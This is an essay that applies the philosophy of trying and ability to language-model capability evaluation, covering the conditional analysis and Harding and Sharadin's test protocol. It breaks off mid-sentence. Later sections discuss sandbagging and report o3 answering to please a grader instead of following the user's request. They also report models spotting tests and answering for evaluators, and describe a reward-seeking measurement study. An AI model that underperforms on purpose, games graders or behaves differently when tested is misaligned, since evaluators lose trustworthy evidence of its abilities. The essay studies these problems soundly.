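# What Could Count as Trying in a Prompted Language Model

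## Language models, and the idea that ability means succeeding if one tries

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who build, buy and regulate these systems make claims about their abilities, for example that a given model can add two-digit numbers, pass a bar exam or write malware. Philosophers have studied claims about ability for much longer, mostly claims about people. One of their best-known ideas is that being able to do something means succeeding at it if one tries. This works well enough for a person throwing darts or playing the piano. It is harder to apply to a language model because nobody has settled what would count as the model trying, or whether anything would.

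### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the network as layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts little by little until the network predicts its training text well. What it computes is a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far:

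P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

After "To be or not to", for instance, a model might put the highest probability on "be". To get there, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer, letting information from some tokens alter the numbers for others. The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns scores into probabilities:

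probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a number the user or developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens.

A single run of the network therefore gives a table of probabilities, not a sentence. A separate sampling procedure repeatedly picks a token from the table, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text. The procedure may always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

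The method of choosing the next token can change how often a model answers correctly, even when the network stays the same. Suppose the text so far is "What is 23 + 34?" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "57" with a score of 4, "67" with a score of 2, and "I", the start of "I can't help with that", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. At temperature 2, they are about 63, 23 and 14 percent. Always taking the top token gives the right answer every time, while drawing at random at temperature 2 gives something else more than a third of the time.

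Here, "the model" means the network with its weights fixed. The background conditions are everything about a test that can vary while the network stays the same, including the sampling method, any tools the model can call, the instructions a developer inserts before the user's message, and the wording of the request. This division is partly a convention. If a developer never lets anyone use a network without a certain filter, one could reasonably count the filter as part of the model.

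A query is one instance of a task, and a prompt is the text the model receives, which contains the query. For addition, the pair 23 and 34 is a query. "What is 23 + 34?" and "Give the sum of 23 and 34" are two prompts for it, and a third might put several solved sums before the unsolved one. Someone who can add would treat all three as the same question, but a language model's result can depend on the prompt. Millière and Buckner report evidence that superficial changes of phrasing sometimes make performance collapse. Sceptics take such collapses to show that the model never grasped the structure of the task. That may be right in many cases, but the new wording could also have led the model to do something other than the task.

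### Base, post-trained and reasoning models

To make a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues documents plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the prompt "What is 23 + 34?", it may well print 57, because many documents follow a sum with its answer. It may also print more sums, as a worksheet would.

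Further training turns this into a post-trained model. Developers first train the network on examples of prompts with good responses, which teach it the format of a conversation. They then adjust it using people's rankings of its responses, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Much of what looks like cooperation in a chatbot comes from this stage, as do most refusals (responses that decline a task).

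Reasoning models, which became prominent after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, get further training, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. Before giving an answer, they write out working, sometimes at great length, still by predicting one token after another. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens, and their number roughly measures how much computation went into the answer. Many developers also offer an effort setting (such as low, medium or high) that changes how much working the model does.

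The fact that a language model was trained to predict the next token does not show that this is all it ever tries to do. Inferring that it does is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks the later stages of training, which optimise the network for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full description of what the system does. Their point does not show that models try to add, only that the training objective alone cannot rule it out.

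### The conditional analysis

Philosophers call the view that ties ability to trying the "conditional analysis." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives its plain form: S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

An example from Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, shows the appeal of the idea that ability means succeeding if one tries. Susie, who is five and throws wildly, says she is able to hit the bullseye on her next throw. Most people hesitate to accept this, just as they hesitate to accept "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will". If ability were bare possibility, her claim would be plainly true, because nothing about her or the dartboard makes a bullseye impossible. The chance that she is able to hit the bullseye also seems to match the chance that she hits it if she tries. Suppose she hits it once in a thousand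 throws. Mandelkern judges the chance that she will be able to hit one at three o'clock to be one in a thousand, even if it is a toss-up whether she will throw at all. The evidence is one philosopher's intuitions and some informal polling, but the judgments are easy to share.

The idea goes back at least to 1748, when Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". In 1912 G. E. Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I should have, if I had chosen". Criticism in the 1950s and 1960s led many philosophers to abandon the idea, but it has since returned in more careful versions. In 2017 Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person is able to do something if there is some available action that they would do it by trying. This handles cases such as an elevator with crossed wires, where a person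 reaches the second floor by trying for the third. In Romy Jaster's 2020 version, a person is able to do something if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it.

The best-known objection is that someone who would succeed if they tried may be unable to try. In Keith Lehrer's 1968 example, a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if they chose to, but the aversion prevents them from making that choice.

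Some philosophers drop the condition about trying and hold that ability is a kind of possibility. Those who keep it can assume that people try to do things, even while they disagree about what trying is, but they cannot assume the same of language models.

### Three ways of failing to add

Suppose three models each receive the prompt "What is 23 + 34?", and a scoring program checks each reply for the number 57. The first model replies "67". The second, a shop's customer service model, replies that it can only help with questions about orders. The third, a base model, continues the prompt as if it were a worksheet, writing "What is 41 + 17? What is 62 + 25?" and more questions like these.

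The program marks all three outputs as failures, which is an accurate record of what happened, but they differ greatly as evidence about ability. The wrong number looks like a mistake in addition, so it counts at least a little against the claim that the model can add. The refusal has almost no bearing on that claim, because the same network might print 57 immediately without the shop's instructions. The worksheet has little bearing on it either, since the network that wrote it may even answer all of its questions correctly if the text continued to an answer key.

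The conditional analysis explains why these verdicts differ. It makes ability depend on what happens when the subject tries, so a failure counts against the ability only if there was an attempt. An attempt here is any episode, successful or not, in which trying, or whatever stands in for it, is present. But this explanation works only because we had already sorted the replies into attempts and non-attempts by intuition. To apply the analysis to a model without relying on intuition, we need a definite condition to replace "S tried to A". If nothing can replace it, the "if" clause is never satisfied, and the analysis can no longer distinguish a model that can add from a program that prints tokens at random.

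Perhaps the user, rather than the model, could be the one who tries. People say that an elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds, though no one thinks elevators make an effort. Mandelkern reads such sentences as being about an unnamed person, so this one means that if you try to make the elevator carry three thousand pounds, it will. One could likewise say that a language model can add if it gives the sum when a user tries to get it.

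That meaning works for many everyday purposes, but it does not help distinguish the three replies. The user typed the same question and wanted the same thing each time, so the user was trying in all three cases. If that is the only trying involved, the refusal and the worksheet count against the ability as much as the wrong number does. An elevator does not raise this difficulty, because when it fails to lift a load, it has not refused or done a different task instead. The difference between the three replies must lie in the model or in the particular exchange.

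Sorting by feel is not very reliable either. The network might have given 57 a much higher probability and produced "67" by an unlucky draw, as in the invented case above. Or the model might have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, in which case the wrong number was no more an honest attempt than the refusal was. A model that refused might also have been unable to do the sum anyway.

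### The evaluator's problem

When a model scores below expectations on a test, either it could not do the task or it did not try to, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Part of the difficulty is ordinary noise, which has ordinary remedies. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against reading a single failed item as a lack of capability, since the cause may be an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer, such as one that looks only for digits and rejects "fifty-seven". It proposes grouping test items that have similar conditions and looking for a stable pattern across each group. Philosophers similarly accept that a good golfer who misses an easy putt has not lost the ability to sink one.

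Grouping deals well with accidents, but it helps much less when a model refuses every item of a certain kind. Such refusal is also a stable pattern, so averaging will only make it look more like an inability.

A model's measured ability can depend heavily on which responses count as attempts. In a hypothetical test of 100 addition queries, a model gives 60 right answers, 10 wrong numbers and 30 refusals. Its accuracy is 60 percent over all the queries and about 86 percent (60 out of 70) over those it answered with a number. The higher figure seems closer to what "can add" ought to mean, but using it requires counting every refusal as a non-attempt and assuming that the refused sums were no harder than the rest. If the model refused mainly the sums it would have got wrong, 86 percent overstates its ability.

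Whether a model that fails was trying matters much more for dangerous tasks than for addition. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons or malware, so a low score on a test of such skills may show only that the training worked under the conditions of the test. Someone with a better prompt, or with the means to train the refusals away, might then find that the model had the ability. Elicitation, the work of finding conditions under which a model shows an ability it has, exists largely because of this worry. But when elicitation also fails, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model tried, and needs some account of what an attempt would have looked like.

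### Six candidates

A candidate is anything in or about a model that might play the role of trying in claims about ability. The first candidate is output aimed at the task. On this view, a model attempts a sum when the best explanation of what it printed is that the output was directed at adding. The second is acceptance, which counts any response that takes up the instruction instead of refusing it as an attempt. The third is a represented goal, a pattern of activity inside the network that carries information about what is to be done. The fourth is reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses on a problem, usually counted in reasoning tokens. The fifth treats trying as the degree to which a model uses its capabilities toward a given goal. The sixth is the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant, so that the trying belongs to the speaker portrayed in the text.

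## What trying is in people, and what a substitute must do

Philosophers disagree about what happens when a person tries to do something. Some think trying is a special event in the mind, some think it is just acting with an intention, and others think it does not even require an intention. What a language model would need in order to try depends on which view is right.

### An inner event in every action

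Suppose a man's arm is numb and paralysed, but he doesn't know it is paralysed. A doctor asks him to raise it. He thinks he has raised it, then looks down and sees it lying on the table. He will probably insist that he at least tried. Since no muscle moved, his trying seems to have happened inside him.

Jennifer Hornsby and Brian O'Shaughnessy both published theories of action in 1980 that rely on cases like this. Candlish and Wilson describe how much the two theories share in *Moving* (1988). In both, every bodily action starts with an event of trying in the brain. Normally the arm then goes up, but in paralysis there is only the trying. David Armstrong had defended a less developed version of the idea.

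Hornsby holds that raising an arm is the same event as trying to raise it, and that this event is over before any muscle contracts. O'Shaughnessy instead holds that a successful trying begins in the brain and extends as far as the arm's rising. Hornsby's view seems to imply that nobody ever sees anyone else act. *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?* (Steward, 2001) avoids this implication by denying that actions happen inside the body, while still holding that all actions are tryings.

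In *The Will*, O'Shaughnessy finds it "wildly improbable" that an intention could take the place of an act of will. If a person intends to raise an arm now, and has a nervous system that turns such intentions into movements, an act of will looks unnecessary. O'Shaughnessy compares leaving it out to painting a portrait without the face, but the comparison conveys his view more than it supports it.

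Cleveland, in *Trying and Mental Causation*, thinks paralysis shows much less than this. A baseball runner who tries to steal second base does nothing besides run, and the running counts as trying because of its purpose. The paralysed man's brain activity counts as trying for the same reason. Brain activity is an odd thing to do for a purpose, but his case gives no reason to think that a similar hidden event lies behind every ordinary movement.

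If Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy are right, a model that tries to add must undergo a mental event distinct from the instruction it received, from any intention to add, and from the tokens it prints. This event would occur in every attempt and start the output. Researchers could in principle look inside the network for an event with that pattern, but neither theory would help them much in deciding whether it was mental. O'Shaughnessy also ties willing closely to the agent's sense of their own body, which a language model does not have.

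### Acting with an intention

Ludwig (2021), in *Let me go and try*, denies that there is any such thing as trying. People try to do things all the time, but the word "try" does not name an event or process that all these occasions share. It is an abbreviation:

x tried to A = x did something with the intention of A-ing

If I tried to open the door, I did something, such as turning the knob or pushing with my shoulder, with the intention of opening it. Trying involves nothing more. Ludwig finds support for this in grammar, since we can count someone's "openings of the door," but "tryings to open the door" is not English. "Try" is useful because it lets us say what someone was aiming at without saying whether they succeeded.

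Ludwig does not find in himself any intentions to perform acts of will. He also asks why such acts should be necessary. If a person can perform an act of will without first performing another, they could presumably move an arm directly.

A model easily meets the "did something" half of this definition, because it prints text. Whether it tried then depends on the other half. The model must have an intention to add, and that intention must guide how it produces the text.

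### Trying without meaning to succeed

Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, think that trying does not require even an intention to succeed. A person who is certain that a brick wall will not fall can still try to push it over, for exercise or to show customers how solid it is. The demonstration would be a fraud if the person only pretended to try. Yet the person need not want the wall to fall and might be horrified if it did.

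Their other main case involves some chance of success. You are playing chess against a much stronger friend, who has a 99 percent chance of winning. Losing would devastate your friend, but so would noticing that you were not trying your hardest, and your friend is good at noticing. You do not care who wins. The sensible thing is to try as hard as you can to win, without wanting or intending to win.

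Ludwig agrees that people can try to do what they think is impossible, but he holds that they also intend to do it. He thinks a person can have a reason to intend something even if the reason isn't to bring it about. On his view, when someone is sure they can't lift a boulder, "I intend to lift this boulder" sounds wrong only because it suggests that they see some chance of lifting it. McGinn, in *Trying*, denies that anyone can try to do what they know can't be done. The wall demonstration is hard to reconcile with McGinn's view. It does less to settle the dispute with Ludwig, which is largely about how broadly the word "intend" applies.

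If Holguín and Lederman are right, a model could try to add without intending, wanting or expecting to get the sum. But they also argue that anyone who tries to do something tries intentionally, so the model would still have to be able to act intentionally. They suspect that trying without the usual attitudes is a mark of cognitive sophistication, and that in much of the animal kingdom trying is a reliable sign of belief, desire and intention. If so, a simple system that tried without any of these would be a stranger case than the chess player.

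### Paralysis, easy success and "trying to try"

All of these philosophers can say that the paralysed man tried. Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy point to the inner event. Ludwig says that the man set an intention going, and that "doing something" is broad enough to cover this, just as "sleeping" can answer "What were you doing?" In a similar case from Holguín and Lederman, someone tries to lift a rock with their mind by staring at it and imagining it rising, and nothing moves. A comparable case would be a language model that gives "57" the highest probability while a filter deletes every reply. A tester who saw only blank replies could not conclude that the model hadn't tried.

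Whether someone who succeeds easily was trying is more disputed. *Are you trying?* (2016) gives the example of toasting a bagel for breakfast, which we would not normally describe as trying to toast it. O'Shaughnessy answers by imagining an onlooker who wrongly suspects an obstacle, such as a broken toaster. The onlooker can say "She will at least try", and seems to be right. From someone who knows the toaster works, the same remark would be misleading but still true. Cleveland compares it to saying "I ate half a pizza" after eating the whole thing.

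Ludwig is not fully convinced. He imagines staying in bed an extra half hour on Saturday. An acquaintance who thinks he has a compulsion to get up and work might say he is trying to stay in bed, but Ludwig doubts this would be true. He allows that "try" may have a strict use, which requires some doubt or difficulty, and a looser one, which does not.

The looser use of "trying" is the one that matters for ability. Holguín and Lederman point out that when you know you can raise your arm effortlessly, you often know that you would raise it if you tried. This would make no sense if raising it effortlessly meant not trying. So a model that prints "57" immediately, with no working, can still have tried.

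Finally, imagine a model that responds to a sum by saying that it tried to try but can't help. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying to try to do something is the same as trying to do it. Anyone who tried to try but failed would have to be holding back on purpose or running into some obstacle, and it is hard to see what either would be. Ludwig finds the phrase odd for the related reason that the first steps toward doing something with the intention of opening a door are already first steps toward opening it. O'Shaughnessy holds that trying itself is not subject to the will. None of these views allows a state between attempting the sum and not attempting it. The model's remark does not settle which happened, since the remark is also output.

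A person can be unable to try without having tried to try and failed. In an example that Holguín and Lederman discuss, a neuroscientist implants a chip that kills a person as soon as it detects the brain events that normally precede trying. Training that makes a model refuse every request of some kind might similarly leave it unable to try to comply, like Lehrer's person with the aversion to red sweets.

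Trying also differs from several things that usually accompany it, including wanting, as the chess player shows. Someone who has bought paint for next weekend intends to paint the house but, on Ludwig's account, is not yet trying to. (Holguín and Lederman allow a looser sense in which buying plane tickets to Nepal counts as trying to climb Everest.) When people say "I can beat him in tennis without even trying", they mean without much effort, and they would still be playing to win. People can also succeed in doing something without trying to. In a case Holguín and Lederman borrow, a runner runs a marathon knowing that it will ruin a pair of heirloom shoes. The runner ruins the shoes, perhaps even intentionally, without trying to.

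### Whether language models have intentions

On Ludwig's account, a model can try only if it has intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) approach this by asking whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they describe, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Li and colleagues then trained separate programs to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and these programs were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

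Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action harder to judge. Coding agents, language models with access to tools such as code editors, can break a large job into parts, write a plan, follow it, test the result and change their approach if the test fails. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. By that standard, coding agents seem to have intentions.

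One complication is that users set the agents' goals. Another is that each session starts with no memory of the last. A third is that training may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two seem to matter little for trying. An accountant who adds up a client's receipts is trying to add them, even though the client chose the task. The intention to add them needs to last only until the sum is done. The patchwork is more worrying because it leaves unclear which tendency, if any, is the intention.

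Goldstein and Levinstein regard models' sensitivity to wording as potentially the most serious threat, because it obscures any unified goal behind a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a different agent, so that the agent in a chess session has the goal of winning at chess and no interest in poetry. Or the behaviour may vary while an underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, stays fixed.

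Both replies create a problem for the claim that a model can add. If each conversation is its own agent, then the thing that tries is not the network whose ability we wanted to know about. If the fixed goal is to please the user, the model may not be aiming at addition. This second problem could be small, since people who add things up to please their employers are still trying to add. But someone would have to show that adding is the model's means of pleasing the user rather than a side effect. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the whole question open and call for research on how well a model's plans survive changes to the prompt.

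Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are much more sceptical. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intentions determine whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that this holds for all language, because any string of marks could have many meanings. They say that language models can't form the intentions that meaning requires, because they learn only from text and have no information about the things words refer to.

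Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the claim about text that many current models also process images, and that even a model that receives only text might form hypotheses about the world that produced it. They also separate what a person's words mean from whether that person has a mind. Someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing French still has many intentions, whatever the sentences mean when that person says them. So a model might have other intentions even if it doesn't intend to mean anything by "57". But it is hard to see how it could intend to add if numerals stood for nothing in its processing.

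### Five requirements for a substitute

It therefore remains unsettled whether language models can try in the sense that people do. But the conditional analysis may still work with a substitute that plays the same role in claims about ability. The list of requirements for such a substitute below is this reference's own, although most of the cases behind it come from the philosophers above.

1. It can be present when the task fails. The paralysed man tried, and so, probably, did the model that answered "67". If only successes counted as attempts, "it would add if it tried" would mean "it would add if it added", which is true of anything, including a stone. There may be a few exceptional tasks for which trying guarantees success. Holguín and Lederman suggest that you can't try to think about Confucius without already thinking about him.

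2. It is aimed at one task and not another. In an example of Ludwig's, a man tries to intimidate someone who is talking back to him. That person is in fact a Harvard professor, but it does not follow that the man is trying to intimidate a Harvard professor. Similarly, a base model that continues a worksheet may print a correct sum without adding being what it was trying to do. It is less clear how fine these distinctions have to be. Holguín and Lederman point out that a bear can try to eat a girl's smartphone with no idea what a smartphone is. At a minimum, a substitute should separate tasks that a model could succeed at independently, such as giving a sum and writing a plausible next question.

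3. Evaluators can detect it without already knowing whether the model has the ability. The friend in the chess example can spot a sham attempt. If this works by comparing your moves with how well you usually play, it won't work on a stranger. Your friend would need other evidence, such as whether you study the board before moving. A new model is a stranger to its evaluators. If their only sign that it did not try is that it failed at something it can do, they are reasoning in a circle.

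4. It can be present on one occasion and absent on another in the same model. The network behind the shop's refusal might add under other instructions. Some features of a network are there both times, such as having seen arithmetic in training. If a feature like that counted as trying, the refusal would be a failed attempt at the sum.

5. It belongs to the thing whose ability is in question. A tennis coach may try desperately to get a player to win, but the player's loss says little about the player's ability if the player was not trying. In the conditional analysis, "S" has to stand for the same thing in "S would A" and "if S tried to A". This causes trouble for the idea that each conversation is a separate agent, unless it is also the conversation, and not the network, that can add.

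### Whether trying must come in degrees

People can try a little or try very hard, and failing after a half-hearted attempt is weaker evidence of inability than failing after a determined one. Holguín and Lederman accept that "try" sometimes means something like "try hard", but they study a more permissive sense, in which any amount of effort could be enough and someone is either trying or not.

A yes-or-no substitute for trying would separate a wrong answer from a refusal, but it would not settle whether a model can do something that it manages only with more effort. Suppose a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly 90 percent of the time at its high effort setting and 20 percent at its low one. If every run counts as an attempt, there is no single answer to whether the model would succeed if it tried.

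One solution is to treat the effort setting as a background condition and say that the model can multiply such numbers at high effort. The substitute can then stay yes-or-no, so degrees do not need to be a sixth requirement. The other solution is to build degrees into the substitute. This fits better with how we talk about people and might catch a model that holds back without refusing, but it requires saying how much trying is enough. The answer can't be "enough to succeed", because then no failure could count against the ability.

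## Output aimed at the task: Harding and Sharadin's proposal

In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted the conditional analysis to machine learning models. They replaced the condition "the model tries to add" with the condition that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at adding. They call this "trying" for convenience, and their account does not depend on whether it really is trying or on whether models are agents.

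### Right answers by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler view, which they think most people in machine learning hold implicitly. On this view, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it succeeds reliably across many queries. Lucky guesses therefore don't count as ability. A program that picks tokens at random will sometimes print 57 after "23 + 34", but it won't keep giving correct sums. The view also allows that a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another can have the same ability throughout, much as an antiques expert keeps their expertise in a badly lit room.

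But a model can also be right by coincidence. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model prints 57. The answer is correct, but it gives no reason to think the model can add, because the model was following an instruction to output a number that happened to be the sum. In a second version, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model prints 57.

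Such coincidences can be perfectly reliable. An evaluator could put the right answer in every prompt, writing "output 57" for 23 + 34 and "output 91" for 45 + 46. Any model that follows simple instructions would then score 100 percent, and on the simpler view it would count as able to add.

Situations like that test can arise by accident. Harding and Sharadin mention BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that it was largely relying on shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Another team found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its good answers to them were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

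Harding and Sharadin therefore require an account of ability to explain why coincidental successes are not evidence of ability and to provide a way of spotting them, a requirement they call non-coincidence. It doesn't rule out every shortcut. If a shortcut gives the right answer in every possible case, they think it fair to say that the model has the ability and exercises it through the shortcut. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model that had memorised all the sums would be able to add two-digit numbers, though not three-digit ones. It is unclear how far real models rely on memorisation. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that studies of addition have found support both for memorisation and for something more general.

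### The definition and its test

Their definition adds an "if" clause to the simpler view:

A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task across queries when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

The prompt that dictates 57 is no longer a problem, because the best explanation of that output is that the model was repeating a number on request. The "if" clause is therefore not satisfied, and the success doesn't count.

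A teleological explanation explains something by what it is aimed at. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations always reduce to causes inside the agent, such as beliefs and desires. Harding and Sharadin think evaluators can set that dispute aside and judge an explanation by its predictions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the model printed 57 because it was adding, it should print 58 if the 23 is changed to 24.

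This leads to a behavioural test with two parts. An output is directed at a task if and only if:

1. the model gives a different output when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, and
2. the model gives the same output when someone changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to the task.

A change to the prompt is relevant if it alters the query and irrelevant if it alters only the wording around it. Evaluators should test only changes that could come up where the model will be used. If all its users will write in English, there is no point in translating the prompt into Finnish.

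The table shows what Harding and Sharadin would expect from a model that can add and that follows instructions.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 becomes 58 | stays 57 | yes |
| The same, after "Whatever I ask, output 57" | stays 57 | stays 57 | no, fails part 1 |
| The same, after a request for a random number from 50 to 60 | probably changes | probably changes | no, fails part 2 |

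The rival explanations should pass tests of their own. If the model in the second row is repeating a requested number, changing the 57 in the instruction to 62 should change the output, and replacing the word "output" with "say" should not.

The test doesn't require a correct answer, so it allows for failed attempts. A model that wrongly answers "67" to 23 + 34 passes if it answers "68" to 24 + 34 and still answers "67" when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34".

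One practical problem is randomness. At temperature 2, the model in the earlier temperature example would give different outputs on two runs of the same prompt more than half the time, so it would often seem to fail part 2 even with no change of wording. The evaluator therefore has to take the most probable token every time or compare many runs of each wording. The random-number prompt also needs several tries, because the model could seem to pass part 2 by chance. If all eleven numbers are equally likely, a single rewording will produce 57 again about 9 percent of the time.

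### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a five-step procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Give the model an input for every query and record the output.
4. Check whether each output was directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away those that were not.
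5. If there is a set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it is able to do the task. If there is no such set, it is not.

The proposal gives the intuitive results for the three failures to add described earlier. The shop's model gives the same reply, that it can only help with orders, whether the prompt contains 23 or 24, so it fails part 1 and step 4 removes its refusal. Step 4 probably removes the worksheet too, since a base model is likely to continue a reworded question with different questions. The wrong number is kept and counts against the model.

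The procedure also allows a fairer comparison between models. Different models do best with different prompts, so giving them all the same prompt can favour some of them. Harding and Sharadin would look for the best conditions for each model separately. Step 4 is supposed to stop an evaluator from giving one model an unfair advantage with prompts that contain the answers.

Other researchers have adopted the framework around the definition more readily than the definition itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) borrows Harding and Sharadin's ideas about specifying which model is being tested, in what background conditions and with what prompting strategy. But none of the seven main elements of its own framework is a check on whether the model attempted the task.

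Step 4 can also discard failures that an evaluator wants to keep. *Semantic Deception* places addition problems inside increasingly distracting text to test whether models can ignore the distraction and compute the sum. If a model's answer changes with the distracting text, it fails part 2, so its wrong answers are non-attempts, even though they are the failures the experiment was designed to detect. Harding and Sharadin could reply that picking a sum out of misleading text is a different task from adding, and that for this task the text belongs to the query. That seems right, but then an evaluator has to specify the ability being tested quite precisely before they can tell which changes are irrelevant.

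### A perfect adder that fails

The next three hard cases, involving 24 + 33, answers that are always one too high, and constant refusal, are this reference's own.

A model that adds perfectly prints 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33. Under part 1, the output should change when the query changes from one problem to the other, so the test as written implies that the model was not directed at adding.

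One could fix this by counting a change as relevant only if it changes the right answer. The problem rarely arises in addition, since only 38 of the 8,100 pairs add up to 57, but it is common in another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. If half the reviews are positive, swapping one review for another leaves the right answer unchanged about half the time, so a perfect classifier would often fail the original test.

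The fix creates a problem by making the test for an attempt depend on the correct answers. A model that gives every sum to the nearest ten, for example, would print 60 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34, although the correct answers differ. It would fail even the repaired test, yet it seems to be making a crude attempt at addition.

Harding and Sharadin could give a better reply. They present the test as only one way of applying their definition, which depends on the best explanation of the output. The hypothesis that the model is adding predicts 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33, so the unchanged output supports it. Likewise, a wider set of sums would show that the rounding model's answers follow the true totals. This case doesn't refute the definition, but evaluators need to compare what each hypothesis predicts instead of only checking whether the output changed.

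It can still be hard to tell whether a change to the prompt rewords the query or makes a new one. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols and sometimes gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped. If 34 + 23 is a rewording of 23 + 34, a model that answers them differently fails part 2, so it made no attempt. If it is a new query, the model may have attempted both sums and got at least one wrong. The test doesn't settle which reading is right, and the choice affects the model's measured ability.

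### A model that is always one too high

A model might print 58 for 23 + 34, 59 for 24 + 34, and 58 again when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". It passes both parts of the test on every query but never gets a sum right, so the protocol counts it as unable to add. That is correct if the model has learned a faulty method, but wrong if it works out the right answer and adds one on purpose. The test can't distinguish these cases because the outputs are identical.

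Harding and Sharadin could reply by comparing explanations. "Adding" predicts 57, while "adding and then adding one" predicts 58, which is what the model prints. On this reply, the second explanation is better, the outputs were aimed at a different task, and step 4 discards them. That is the right result for the deliberate error, but the same reasoning would also discard the outputs of the faulty method. Any consistent mistake could be redescribed as success at the task of making that mistake. Harding and Sharadin want failed attempts to be possible, so they can't choose the best explanation by predictive accuracy alone.

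A less artificial faulty method shows what else might count. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models, which write a number from left to right, look only one digit ahead for a carry when they add. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so they carry only if the units column does, and that column is two digits ahead. The units do carry, and the answer is 402, but looking one digit ahead isn't enough to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. A model's errors on sums like this are plainly failed attempts at adding, because the same method gives the right answer whenever one digit of lookahead is enough. The model that is always one too high gives no correct answers to support the same reading.

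The other reply is to look inside the network. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test can't distinguish between tasks that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions, and that evaluators may sometimes have to study what the model computes. Finding 57 represented inside the network before it prints 58 would be suggestive but not conclusive, since a faulty method could also reach the right sum and then introduce an error at the last step.

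Another way to use behaviour is to change what the model stands to gain. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) separate capabilities, which show up in how behaviour varies with task difficulty, from propensities, which show up in how it varies with incentives. In an arithmetic test, for example, longer numbers increase the difficulty, while telling the model that high scorers will be shut down changes its incentives. If an error disappears when the model has no reason to make it, the error was probably deliberate, whereas a faulty method should give the same wrong answers whatever the incentives. This test would not detect a model that deliberately errs in every situation.

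### Separating two aims that produce the same output

Incentives are hard to change convincingly, because a model may not believe what it is told about them in a prompt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by changing the model's beliefs through training. They wanted to distinguish a model that aims to serve the user from one that aims to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The two behave the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

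The difference is sometimes visible in an ordinary exchange. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and returned 4. Other models identified such prompts as tests and gave whatever answer they predicted the evaluators wanted.

So Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos, textbooks and similar documents about what each party prefers. Most of these preferences were about harmless matters of style. In the programming language Python, for example, one can build a list with a loop over several lines or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model read that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy read the reverse. The documents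 never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

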